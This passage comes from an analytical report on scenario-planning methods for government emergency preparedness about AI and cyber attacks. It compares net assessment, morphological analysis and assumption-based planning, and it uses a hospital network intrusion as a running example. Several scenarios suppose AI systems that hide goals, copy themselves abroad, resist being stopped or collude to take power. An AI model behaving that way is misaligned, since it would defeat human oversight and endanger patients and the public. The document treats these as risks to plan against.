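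A simple calculation can combine these. It assumes that open models trail the best closed systems by eight months, that defenders get each closed system as soon as it exists, and that attackers have only open models. It also assumes that a bank repairs a flaw one month after a system can find it, while a hospital takes twelve months because medical equipment makers must approve every change. These figures are invented for the example. The table shows the result after two years, with flaws graded by the length of task needed to find them.

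| Trend in task length | Best closed system | Open models, used by attackers | Bank has repaired flaws up to | Hospital has repaired flaws up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 8 months | 8 hours | 4 hours | 7 hours | 3 hours |
| Doubles every 4.7 months | 34 hours | 11 hours | 30 hours | 6 hours |
| Doubles every 4.7 months for a year, then stops | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |

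On both continuing trends, the bank is ahead of the attackers and the hospital is behind them. The faster trend widens the hospital's gap from about one hour of task length to about five, but doesn't change who is exposed. In this model, a defender is safe if it repairs flaws in less time than open models take to catch up. If the hospital cut its repair time from twelve months to six, it would be ahead of the attackers on either trend. A planner deciding between the 8-month and 4.7-month trends would learn more by finding out how long hospitals take to make repairs, which a government can both measure and influence.

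The plateau helps the hospital most. Open models reach the 6-hour level after 20 months and the hospital finishes its repairs after 24, so the attackers' advantage ends, which never happens if growth continues.

Both sides will also change their behaviour. Attackers who can't get into the bank will try its suppliers or attack the hospital instead. Some may try to steal a closed system, and a hostile state could build its own. Among the defenders, a ministry could make manufacturers approve repairs faster, hospitals could disconnect their oldest machines, and developers could delay releasing open models until others have had time to prepare. At least three outcomes are plausible, depending on which of these responses come first.

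If repairs become faster than the spread of open models, defenders keep their lead. AI systems find flaws in hospital software and manufacturers fix them within months. Break-ins continue, but mainly because attackers trick staff into giving up passwords. For this outcome, the government would need to arrange early access to new AI systems for hospitals and have some legal power over manufacturers that are slow to fix flaws.

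In the second outcome, banks are safe, but hospitals, town councils, small water companies and others that run old equipment are not. Break-ins increase every year, but no single one is bad enough to make ministers act. This is also the answer to Bracken's question, because it is what happens if repair times stay as they are. The government would need teams that can help organisations too small to have their own, and hospitals would need to practise working without a network.

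In the third outcome, the lag disappears because somebody steals the best closed system or a company releases an equally good open one. On the faster trend, attackers could carry out 34-hour tasks after two years, while the bank would have repaired flaws only up to the 30-hour level and the hospital only up to the 6-hour level. Even careful organisations would be exposed for a time. The government would need a way to get emergency repairs to thousands of organisations within days, and help from other states to find and shut down copies of the stolen system.

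All three outcomes are worth keeping because they call for different preparations. Finding them required no estimate of how likely each was. They rest on a crude measure, though, because the time a person would need for a task does not show whether defenders would notice the attack halfway through. Naam's finding that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in real work than in tests is another reason to treat the hours as rough. The eight-month lag is also a weak point. Assumption-based planning, which tests the beliefs a plan depends on, is designed to examine weak points of this kind.

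### Objections to the method

Outsiders have seldom been able to read the Pentagon's assessments, so they usually can't dispute them as an engineer can dispute a number in a published risk register. The engine faults of the Soviet bombers suggest that secrecy can also make the assessments themselves worse. *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*, a hostile review in The National Interest of a biography by two of Marshall's former staff, notes that even the biographers call the office's dealings with its contractors "opaque". The biographers' research centre reportedly received almost 3 million dollars a year from the office, about 40 per cent of the centre's budget.

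Defenders of the method reply that much of the material is public. Skypek cites Cohen to this effect, and Bracken compares net assessors to investors who read the same company accounts as everyone else and draw better conclusions. This shows that a government could publish a net assessment of AI and cyber attack, but it does not help anyone check the assessments that remain classified.

Even a published assessment is hard to score, because it offers several outcomes and makes no recommendations. Early assessments also had more basic problems. A declassified memorandum from the Department of Defense (1974) agreed with the message of one assessment but called its measures "rather crude" and warned that anyone moderately expert could partly discredit them. In 1999, according to The National Interest, Marshall himself conceded that analysts still had no framework for judging the effects of information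 warfare, a subject close to the cyber example.

Supporters can point to some successes. According to Skypek, the office identified Northeast Asia as a region of growing strategic importance in 1977, well before this was a common view in Washington. But supporters choose their examples after the event, and critics can do the same. According to The National Interest, Marshall consistently thought the Soviet Union used its strategic resources more efficiently than the United States, and he was wrong. A fairer test would require assessors to write down in advance what they would expect to see if each outcome were under way. In the cyber example, they might expect the second outcome to raise the share of break-ins that occur at organisations with old equipment. If the share fell for two years, they would have to explain why.

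The objection about rivalry is that assessors who assume it may leave out scenarios of cooperation. Skypek says net assessors regard relations between states as inherently competitive. In a 1972 report quoted by The National Interest, Marshall called the arms competition with the Soviet Union "endless" for planning purposes. The Soviet Union dissolved 19 years later. An assessor who makes the same assumption about frontier AI might describe it as a race between the United States and China and never write a scenario in which the two cooperate to stop a dangerous system.

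Bracken, however, insists that strategy involves more than rivalry, and he criticises studies that look at nothing else. Marshall's work on Soviet bureaucracy made the enemy look less purposeful and efficient than most American analysts assumed. He did not always exaggerate the threat either. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and Schutte reports that Marshall thought the gap was a myth and told one of Kennedy's aides. But Bracken and Marshall were careful practitioners. Analysts using the method study who is competing with whom, so they will consider a scenario about cooperation only if somebody decides to add it.

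Accidents are harder to fit into net assessment because they may involve no adversary. Marshall did work on one kind of accident in 1961, when he sat on a panel, chaired by the economist Thomas Schelling, that studied how a false alarm or a misread movement of forces could start a nuclear war. According to Schutte, the panel's recommendations included better warning and a direct line between the US and Soviet governments. During the Cuban missile crisis the following year, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up to 12 hours to arrive and be decoded. The line was in place by June 1963. Comparing both sides was useful here because the main danger of an accident on one side was the other side's reaction.

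The same reasoning would apply if an American AI system got into a Chinese hospital's network by mistake and Beijing took it for an attack. It can be stretched to cover a system that has escaped its developer's control, if the system changes its behaviour when people try to stop it, since a team can then play the system in a war game. But if a faulty update to an AI system shuts down a hospital's computers, there is no second side to assess, so planners who chose scenarios only by net assessment would probably overlook this case.

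## Building a set by combining the main uncertainties

Net assessment tends to miss incidents that have no opponent behind them, such as a faulty update that shuts down a hospital's computers. Planners can easily include these incidents by listing two possible causes, attack and accident. They then list the possible answers to other questions that would change the response, such as whether the developer cooperates, combine the answers, and drop the combinations that make no sense.

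Planners can use this method even when nobody can say which future is likely, because they can still identify the differences between futures that would change what they need. A set that covers those differences has a good chance of containing something close to what happens, at least in the respects that matter for the response. The method also shows planners what they have left out. If they list 32 combinations and keep five, they can explain why they rejected the other 27, which they could not do if they had imagined five scenarios without listing the alternatives.

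### Shell before the oil shock

According to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), the strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Wiener defined a scenario as an imagined sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points. Scenario planning became well known through the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack was one of its pioneers.

In the early 1970s, Shell's planners wrote a set of scenarios ranging from one in which oil-producing states restricted supply to one in which there was no crisis and growth continued. When war between Egypt and Israel led to an oil embargo in October 1973, Shell's managers had already worked through a disruption of supply. The planners had not predicted the war, but their scenarios dealt with the producers' revenues and the supply of oil, so managers could think about a shortage without knowing what would cause it.

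The evidence that this helped Shell is weaker than the story's fame suggests. Managers had thought about a disruption, but that doesn't show which investments they changed or how the company would have fared without the scenarios. Much of the story also comes from Wack himself, who wrote two *Harvard Business Review* articles about ten years after the embargo, when he had retired from Shell. Scenario planning is supposed to counter habits such as tunnel vision, but Abdelwahed and colleagues say the evidence that it does is mixed.

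### The two-by-two matrix

The simplest way to combine uncertainties is to take two, give each two possible outcomes, and write one scenario for each of the four combinations. Thomas Chermack's *Using Scenarios* (2022), a handbook for organisations, reproduces a matrix that Wack drew in 1968 for Shell's French company. One axis was whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and the other was whether France would liberalise its oil market or leave it as it was. No notes survive to explain why he chose those two uncertainties.

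Wack also drew a matrix that sorted the oil-exporting countries by the size of their reserves and their "absorptive capacity", roughly how much oil income they could put to use. It classified countries rather than futures, but it could help someone write a set of scenarios, because a country with large reserves and little use for more income has less reason to keep pumping.

A large part of the matrix's appeal is that people can keep four scenarios in mind during a meeting. The drawback is that planners settle everything outside the two axes arbitrarily. Suppose the hospital's planners choose as their axes where the AI system is running and whether its developer admits the system is its own. They still have to decide in each box whether the break-in was an attack or a mistake. If they happen to make it an attack in both boxes where the developer denies ownership, they will not rehearse a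 case in which the developer denies ownership and the break-in was a mistake.

The ends of the axes need care too. Chermack cautions that yes-or-no ends easily produce a good future, a bad one and more of the same. He recommends ends that differ in kind, with three or four descriptions for each. In the hospital case, "the developer helps" and "the developer doesn't help" would make a poor axis. A better axis would give officials a problem to work out at either end. At one end, the developer shares all its records but insists that only its own engineers touch the system. At the other, it hands over control at once but has kept no records.

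### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis extends the matrix to as many axes as planners want, with two or more values on each. Planners list the axes and their values, then check whether each pair of values from different axes could occur together, a step called cross-consistency assessment. If two values could not occur together, planners remove every combination that contains both.

A version of the hospital case with three axes shows how the method works. The system runs either only on the developer's machines or also on rented machines abroad. The developer either admits or denies that the system is its own. The developer either can or cannot stop the system without outside help. These axes make eight combinations. They also form three pairs of axes, each with four pairs of values, so the planners have 12 judgements to make. They might reject one pair of values, judging that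 a developer needs outside help to stop a system on machines it does not control.

| Where the system runs | Developer | Can stop it without help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machines | Admits | Yes | Keep |
| Developer's machines | Admits | No | Keep |
| Developer's machines | Denies | Yes | Keep |
| Developer's machines | Denies | No | Keep |
| Also abroad | Admits | Yes | Remove |
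| Also abroad | Admits | No | Keep |
| Also abroad | Denies | Yes | Remove |
| Also abroad | Denies | No | Keep |

Rejecting one pair of values removes two combinations, because the third axis can take either value. With five two-valued axes, it would remove eight of the 32.

Judging pairs of values instead of whole combinations saves more work as the number of axes grows. N axes with v values each have v^N combinations but need only v² × N(N − 1)/2 pairwise judgements. When the axes have different numbers of values, planners find the number of judgements by multiplying the two numbers for each pair of axes and adding up the results. Ritchey (2015) gives an example with five axes of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4 values, which have 768 combinations but only 144 pairs. To map possible futures for AI, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*,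 used 14 axes, four with four values and ten with three, which have about 15.1 million combinations but only 981 pairs.

| Axes | Combinations | Pairwise judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Three with two values | 8 | 12 |
| Five with two values | 32 | 40 |
| Ritchey's five | 768 | 144 |
| Six with five values | 15,625 | 375 |
| Kilian and colleagues' 14 | 15,116,544 | 981 |

The pairwise check saves no work with five two-valued axes, because an official could read all 32 combinations. Six five-valued axes produce 15,625 combinations, which is too many to read, but they require only 375 pairwise judgements, which a group could make in a few days.

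The consistency check still leaves too many combinations. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, reports that it can remove 90 or even 99 per cent of the combinations in a typical field. Removing 99 per cent of 15,625 leaves about 156, which is more than any government will rehearse. Planners therefore need some other basis for choosing among the coherent combinations that remain.

Kilian and colleagues dealt with the problem by asking experts to rate the impact and likelihood of every value, then having software group the pairs with similar ratings. This brings back the estimates the method was supposed to avoid. The experts also found the rating difficult. The researchers received 79 sets of answers on likelihood but only 42 on impact, and participants with only basic knowledge of the field gave widely scattered ratings.

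A related method, cross-impact balance analysis, uses a stricter test. Analysts judge how strongly each value pushes the others up or down, and software looks for combinations in which the pushes balance. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) applies this method to the state of the world in 2040. Its 11 factors give 4.05 million combinations, very few of which are stable enough to last. The test is good for finding where the world might settle, but it suits crisis planning less well, because a crisis is often an unstable combination that does its damage in the few weeks it lasts.

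### The British AI 2030 scenarios

The Government Office for Science has built two sets of AI scenarios by combining uncertainties. For the first, in 2023, it consulted over 70 experts from industry, universities and government. The team chose five factors that were important and very uncertain: how capable AI would be, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far states would cooperate. Each factor had two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gives 32 combinations.

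The team tested each outcome against every other and removed 19 combinations it found implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, dropping eight that had passed the consistency check.

GO-Science did this work quickly, for the international AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. The first edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, acknowledges that some evidence or perspectives may be missing as a result. GO-Science also deliberately left out largely favourable futures. Officials published the report in April 2025, and departments across government have used it to test their policies.

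The June 2026 revision has six uncertainties, and each is an axis on which every scenario gets a score from 1 to 5. Reviewers had pointed out that the old axis for AI use mixed two questions, how widely people use AI and what it does to their jobs, so the office gave job losses their own axis. This makes it easier to describe a future in which most firms use AI and most people keep their jobs. The office also moved limits on computing power and data from the access axis to the capability axis, since they mainly affect how fast AI improves.

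| 2026 scenario | AI in 2030 | What else is different | Nearest scenario in the 2023 set, and the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little autonomy for AI; most harms contained | *AI Disappoints*, with adoption cut from 2 to 1 |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Freely downloadable models nearly match the best; misuse is widespread | *AI Wild West*, with capability cut from 3 to 1 |
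| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People still oversee most work; allies share safety standards | New |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Many office workers lose their jobs; profits go abroad | *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, with adoption raised from 3 to 5 |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race; AI systems with hidden goals control critical systems | *AI on a Knife Edge*, with safety cut from 4 to 1 |

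Most of the changes follow from what happened to AI after 2023 or from second thoughts about whether the scenarios were consistent. *AI Disappoints* became Slow Burn because the office no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint outright. Even the lowest score for capability now means systems substantially better than those of 2026. The office raised adoption in Transformation Economy because AI could not replace so many workers unless most firms used it. It added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities. It gives no likelihoods for any of the five scenarios.

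A one-point difference on these scales should not carry much weight. Slow Burn's score for access to AI is 3 in its description but 2 in the annex that lists the changes.

### The Centre for Future Generations set

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025), published for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios. In *Plateau*, AI runs into technical limits. In *Big AI*, a few companies dominate. In *Diplomacy*, a serious incident slows development. In *Arms Race*, the United States and China compete for a decisive advantage. In *Take-off*, AI speeds up its own development. Each scenario has two endings.

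The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept the nine that would change major decisions and were as independent as possible. Each was a yes-or-no statement with a definition. For example, an international safety agreement counted only if at least 20 countries or regions signed it, including the United States, the European Union and China. These statements are more precise than the British scales, and an official could check in a few years which had come true.

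Nine yes-or-no factors make 512 combinations. The team removed some by looking at pairs and at groups of three, and it gives four rules:

- If AI cannot automate AI research, leave out worlds in which nobody has found a reliable way to make AI share its developer's goals.
- If there is no international agreement, one developer cannot be a clear front-runner while the American lead over China is narrow.
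- If powerful open models exist, include only worlds in which people misuse them on a large scale.
- If AI cannot automate AI research, there is no arms race.

Together these rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team reduced these to about ten by grouping similar combinations and judging which groups mattered most to policy. As in Britain, the final choice depended on judgement.

The team then asked 20 experts for comments and revised the set in response. In the first draft of *Arms Race*, competition ended in open conflict. Some reviewers thought a long, tense rivalry was also plausible, so the team added it as a second ending.

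The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* simplifies its longer method for readers to two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. These give only four combinations, so at least two of the five scenarios must share one. The factors that distinguish those two are in the longer method.

### Who chooses the axes

If planners don make a factor one of their axes, it may never vary, however many combinations they list. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that public trust could be one of the most important influences on how widely people use AI, but trust is not one of its six axes. Trust appears in some of the scenarios, but readers can't tell from them what would happen if only trust were different.

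The Centre for Future Generations set aside ten of its 25 factors because they were "upstream", meaning they mattered mainly through their effect on something else. These include poor security at AI companies, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and a company passing one of its own danger thresholds without the promised safeguards. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to describe the world of 2030 without counting the same thing twice. An emergency planner would probably have kept them, because events like these can start an emergency. Some return in the stories, such as an invasion of Taiwan in one ending, but a planner who used only the nine factors would miss them.

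The choice of experts also affects the axes. The centre excluded people who worked in the AI industry to keep commercial interests out, which was sensible, but company staff know most about how their systems behave. It invited specialists in AI forecasting, Chinese policy, American security and biological risks. People who run hospitals would probably have suggested other axes, such as whether staff can still phone one another when the network is down.

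Planners can choose axes by asking whether the two ends of each would lead to different preparations. An axis for whether the system runs at home or abroad passes this test, because only a system abroad requires help from another state. An axis for the developer's size might not pass if officials would use the same powers against large and small developers.

### What a vote removes

Voting lets many experts share the decision instead of leaving it to a small team. But votes are counted for each scenario separately, so the winning scenarios may not be varied as a set. Suppose 70 experts each choose five scenarios from 13. If ten of them think a strange combination is vital and the other 60 find it hard to imagine, it gets ten votes. It then ranks below a familiar combination that 30 experts find fairly useful, even if the familiar one resembles a scenario that has already won a place.

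Something like this may have happened in 2023 with two of the five scenarios that won the vote, *AI on a Knife Edge* and *Unpredictable Advanced AI*. Their combinations were far apart on the axes, with safety scores of 4 and 1, but the stories people wrote from them both dealt with AI systems that do not share their operators' goals. The office merged the two scenarios in the 2026 revision because they overlapped.

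Grouping can also remove awkward cases, as can choosing scenarios for their policy relevance. The Centre for Future Generations left out a future with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely", but because the team thought misuse mattered more for policy and wanted a manageable number of scenarios. The decision is defensible, and the centre is unusually open about it. But a government that used this set would not consider what it could lose by banning open models that were doing no great harm.

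Planners could choose most of the scenarios by vote and reserve one place for the combination that its supporters defend most strongly. Or they could avoid voting by using few enough axes to keep every combination, as one pilot does with three.

### Combinations that cannot happen, but do

Ritchey gives three reasons for rejecting a pair of values: they contradict each other by definition, they are highly implausible together given what we know of the world, or they violate a norm. Ritchey says planners should be careful when rejecting pairs because of a norm and should label such rejections clearly. Only the first reason is safe to rely on, because no discovery will let a system run solely on the developer's machines and also on somebody else's. The second can fail if what planners know is wrong or incomplete.

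British pandemic planning shows the danger of wrongly ruling out a combination. Suppose health officials in 2019 had used two axes, the kind of virus (influenza or something else) and the scale of the outbreak (contained or worldwide). Because they expected a new disease other than influenza to kill 200 people, they might well have crossed out the box for a worldwide outbreak of something else, where COVID-19 belonged. Morphological analysis would have required somebody to give a reason for crossing out the box, though it would not have corrected the officials' belief. The *List of Terms pertaining to Morphological Analysis* includes recording the reasoning behind each judgement. A chief scientist who read "SARS did not spread worldwide" beside the crossed-out box could have asked whether the next coronavirus might.

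Planners could make a similar mistake in the hospital example by assuming that a developer able to stop the system has no reason to deny owning it, and rejecting that pair too. This would remove only one more combination, leaving five, because the first rejected pair has already removed the other. But a company might quietly switch the system off and still deny owning it to avoid a lawsuit. The hospital would get its network back, but nobody could find out what had happened or whether it would happen again. A government that had kept this scenario might have given itself the legal power to make companies preserve their records.

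Some of the centre's rules look doubtful for the same reason. It assumed that no arms race would start before AI could speed up AI research at least threefold, but governments compete over what they expect or fear as well as what exists. Kennedy, for example, campaigned on a missile gap that Marshall considered a myth. The rule about a front-runner has a different problem. The centre defines a narrow American lead as less than a year. If that includes no lead at all, a Chinese developer could be the clear front-runner, and the rule would remove a future that many governments would want to consider.

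The rule about goals matters most for the hospital. The centre reasoned that AI systems are less likely to become highly capable without automated AI research, so it matters less whether they share their developer's goals. Like the Canadian futures, the resulting scenarios largely leave out an ordinary system that gets into a hospital's network against its developer's wishes.

The British set has a gap too, because none of its five scenarios combines very capable AI with low use. The office generally assumed that people use AI more as it becomes more capable, but it accepts that this combination could occur, for example if developers restrict access. Planners therefore can't use the set to test whether officials would notice progress that stays inside the laboratories.

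Checking pairs can also miss impossible combinations, because three values may conflict even if any two of them are compatible. The centre checked some groups of three, but checking all of them takes more work. Nine factors with two values each require 144 judgements for pairs and 672 for groups of three.

### From a future world to an emergency plan

The British scenarios describe the world in 2030, but an emergency planner needs to know what happens on a particular night. In Take-Off, for example, AI systems have hidden goals and significant control over critical systems, but the scenario does not specify whom a hospital manager should call. Abdelwahed and colleagues criticize morphological analysis and cross-impact balance more generally for producing an end state rather than a sequence of events.

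The Government Office for Science made its scenarios broad so that every department could use them, and it asks departments to write narrower stories within them. The scenarios don't include the hospital break-in, but a department could add it to each one, and the plan that would work depends on the scenario. In Augmented Growth, allies share safety standards, so the government could expect some help from other states in tracing the system. In Open Frontier, the system may be a modified copy of a free model, with no developer who could switch it off. In Take-Off, the hospital may depend on AI to run its wards, so shutting systems down could also harm patients.

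The Centre for Future Generations tells its stories year by year, which gives planners more to use. In one ending of *Plateau*, a company releases a powerful open model with protections meant to stop people from altering it for harmful purposes. In December 2027 a group of researchers breaks the protections, and uncensored copies start to circulate. The company urges everyone to strengthen their defences, but few take the warning seriously, and criminals later attack retailers and local governments. An official could stop the story in December 2027 and ask what the government should do that week.

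Scenarios with specific dates become outdated, however. *Plateau* has progress levelling off by late 2026, but the METR researchers at Anthropic found it speeding up at that time. The idea of a slowdown is still usable because it could come later. *Slow Burn*, which the British office published almost a year after *Plateau*, puts it after 2028. A planner can keep the combination and change the dates.

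### Measuring how varied a set is

Most teams judge informally whether their scenarios differ enough. Abdelwahed and colleagues propose a way to score this. The analyst chooses the factors that matter, and two scenarios count as different only if they end with different values on at least one of those factors. The score is the number of scenarios in the set if they all differ from one another, and zero if any two end the same way.

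They illustrate this with a simplified version of the oil crisis, using two factors: whether the oil producers act together, and whether the region is at war. In one story, war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally, and the producers impose an embargo. In another, the producers split, there is no war, and the economy grows. The two stories end differently, so the pair scores two. Adding a third story, in which the producers split and there is a war, would raise the score to three. Adding a fourth with the same events in another order would reduce the score to zero, because it has no new ending.

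Their program, Polyscene, searches for the largest set of different endings it can reach within a fixed number of events. It does not rank them by likelihood, so a familiar future has no advantage over a strange one. The researchers tested it on conflicts between six countries, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events. The countries form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of war and peace. The program produced eight scenarios, with wars between five of the pairs. Three wars broke out among these countries in the next five years, and all three were in the set.

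Five of the 15 pairs picked at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including all three wars, but a well-informed person in 2021 would also have done better than chance. The researchers, who published in 2026, knew which wars had happened, and this could have influenced the rules they gave the program even if they tried to avoid it. In a second test, on shipping routes, the program found both the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

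The score depends entirely on the factors the analyst chooses. If the hospital's name is one of them, ten break-ins at ten hospitals score ten, although they all test the same telephone number. The measure would also have given the two overlapping British scenarios the maximum score, because their safety scores differed. A planner could instead choose factors that describe the response, such as whether officials need another state's help. The ten break-ins would then score zero until somebody removed the duplicates.

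Counting endings also leaves out how events lead to them. A hospital could lose its network within an hour, or department by department over six months. The measure counts these as one outcome because the hospital ends up in the same condition, although the slower loss would leave time to respond.

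## Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

A fast and a slow loss of a hospital's network count as two scenarios only if the plan works in one and fails in the other. Suppose the plan is for the hospital to ring the ministry when its computers fail. In the fast loss, somebody rings within the hour. In the slow one, each department may blame its old machines, so nobody rings. Planners therefore need both scenarios to test this plan.

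Planners can start with a plan and look for futures in which it would fail. A scenario belongs in the set if it shows a way for the plan to fail that the other scenarios don't. Officials can do this without agreeing on how AI will develop, as long as they agree on what their own plan needs, which they know far more about. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) makes a related argument about climate change, that searching for better predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

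The drawback of this method is that it requires a plan to test. A government that has no plan for AI can start from what it would do today, but that may be very little.

### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990. The Army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends, a method that became hard to defend once the Soviet empire collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes five steps, meant mainly for improving an existing plan.

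Planners first list the assumptions behind the plan and pick out the essential ones, meaning those that would force a significant change to the plan if they proved false. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces. It had spent a great deal on preparing to do so, but its plans would hardly change if it had to fight alone, so this assumption was not essential. It also assumed that its long-range weapons would work, and this assumption was essential because the whole concept depended on them.

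Unwritten assumptions are often more useful to find than written ones. The RAND team read the Army's documents, interviewed the people who wrote them, and found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for statements that express a real choice and asking what must be true of the world for that choice to be right. "The ministry will rely on the developer to switch the system off" is more revealing than "The ministry will respond promptly", because the ministry could have planned to switch the system off itself, but nobody plans to respond slowly.

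The next step is to find which essential assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make them false within the period the plan covers. To find such events, a RAND team asked 16 colleagues, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine that they had just woken from a 30-year sleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before working out what the Army was now for. They asked about things they thought might have changed, such as whether the United Nations now had enough military force to impose sanctions. The team then matched these possible changes with the assumptions they threatened.

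Dewar and colleagues advise against shortening the list of assumptions too early. The Army's plans once depended on having large forces in Europe, and few people expected the Soviet threat to disappear and remove the need for them. If the list becomes unmanageable, Dewar and colleagues would drop the assumptions with the lowest combination of importance and probability. Planners would therefore still use rough likelihoods, but only to choose among assumptions they already know are essential and vulnerable.

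Planners then set signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption becoming less safe. A good signpost is hard to misread and hard to fake. When Shell was considering an expensive platform for the Troll gas field in the North Atlantic, the case for building it depended on high gas prices, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit Soviet oil and gas to 35 per cent of the market. Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which Soviet reform ended that limit, and they named people whose rise would suggest that reform was coming, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as an adviser in 1985.

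The last two steps produce actions. A shaping action is meant to control whether the assumption fails, usually by protecting it, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. People planning a picnic can't stop the rain, but they can hedge by clearing a space indoors and putting the barbecue under the eaves before it starts. Shell hedged against lower oil prices by cutting the platform's cost and refusing to buy other oil companies while they were expensive. After the price fell, it bought reserves at half what they had cost six months earlier. This story comes from a book by Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner, and it has the same weakness as Wack's account of the oil embargo, since a planner is describing the success of planning.

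Dewar and colleagues recommend looking for good hedges by writing a scenario in which an assumption behind the plan has already failed. Planners then have to treat the failure as certain and decide what they would do. Scenarios come near the end of this method, and planners write each one to explore a specific weakness.

The table shows the steps applied to the simplest hospital plan, in which the developer spots the intrusion, calls the ministry and switches the system off.

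| Assumption | How it could fail | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer notices the intrusion | Its records don't show what the system does on outside networks | It misses a planted intrusion in an exercise | Require better records | Give hospitals a number for reporting odd behaviour |
| The developer admits the system is its own | It fears a lawsuit | A developer disputes a smaller incident | Reduce penalties for prompt reports | Build a government team that can trace systems |
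| The developer can stop the system | The system copies itself to machines abroad | A system copies itself in a safety test | Tighten security at developers | Agree on help with other states |
| The trouble begins on a day somebody can name | Departments fail one by one over months | Unexplained faults increase across several hospitals | None obvious | Audit hospital networks regularly |

Planners rarely write down assumptions like the fourth. Its signpost is also the weakest, because old equipment could cause the same faults. This ambiguity is common in slow crises.

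A ministry can't do everything in the table at once. Dewar and colleagues decide what to do now by asking whether there will be a warning and whether it will leave enough time to act. The ministry should start negotiating an agreement with another state now, because that might take two years and a system could copy itself abroad in an hour. Publishing a reporting number can wait for the first warning, since the ministry could do it within a day.

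There is little evidence that the method improves plans. Dewar and colleagues accept that this can't be proved in the short term, and they call the method a success because Army planners found it useful. But planners might also find a method useful because it reassures them about a bad plan.

### RAND's eight AGI scenarios

RAND returned to the method in 2025 to explore how AGI could change the balance of power between countries. For *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing work and interviewed 26 AI researchers, former policymakers and other experts. They chose scenarios for their consequences and included unlikely ones, quoting Thomas Schelling's warning about "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

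| Scenario | What happens | One assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries build AGI, and the United States and its allies stay ahead | Allies help to keep advanced chips from rivals |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China build roughly equal AGI and use it in their rivalry | AGI remains too expensive for anyone but large firms and states |
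| The Wild Frontier | Many states, companies and other groups use AGI, and governments lose power | AGI is cheap and easy to develop |
| The Corked Bottle | A treaty restricts AGI, but the United States and China both evade it | A serious AI incident comes early enough to prompt a treaty |
| The New '90s | The United States controls the most advanced AGI and leads the world | AI helps attackers more than defenders, so the government takes control |
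| Authoritarian Advantage | China gains influence while democracies struggle with unrest and unemployment | AGI corrects old weaknesses of authoritarian rule, such as bad advice to leaders |
| The AGI Coup | AGI systems take power from people | The systems cooperate with one another and human oversight fails |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China fears permanent decline and takes radical action, perhaps over Taiwan | Control of chips is enough to hold a rival back |

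Pavel and colleagues' scenarios draw as much on the matrix as on assumption-based planning. One axis is whether one actor or several develop AGI, and the other has four outcomes: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or AGI development stops. The paper discusses the assumptions behind each scenario but doesn't start from a particular plan or recommend specific policies, so a government using the scenarios has to supply its own plan.

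For example, American officials could use this kind of search to test their restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The restrictions work in the two scenarios where the United States leads. In Cold War 2, China builds comparable AGI despite them. In The Wild Frontier, they are ineffective because other producers learn to make the chips or AGI needs less computing power than expected. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, they slow China down, and China considers using force as a result. Pavel and colleagues compare China's position with Japan's before Pearl Harbor, when American sanctions helped persuade the Japanese government that war was better than decline.

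This gives officials three assumptions to watch: that China can't get the chips elsewhere, that AGI needs a very large number of them, and that China will accept falling behind. More money for enforcement might make it harder for China to get the chips elsewhere, but it wouldn't change how many AGI needs, and it could make China less willing to accept falling behind.

Another assumption is that whoever builds AGI first keeps a lasting advantage. Pavel and colleagues consider this unsettled, since a country that follows closely might get most of the benefits. Some plans still depend on it. In exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

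The eight scenarios are less useful to the hospital. The Corked Bottle begins with an AI system damaging critical infrastructure but moves quickly to the treaty. A health ministry would have to take the damage as its starting point and write the rest of the scenario itself. Pavel and colleagues say they set out to explore extreme outcomes, and that their choice of experts may have tilted the scenarios towards technical questions about AI.

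### Robust decision making

Assumption-based planning depends on somebody thinking of the ways a plan could fail, while robust decision making, another RAND method, uses computers to search for them. Analysts test plans in a great many futures instead of building a plan around one best estimate, as Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) explain in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*.

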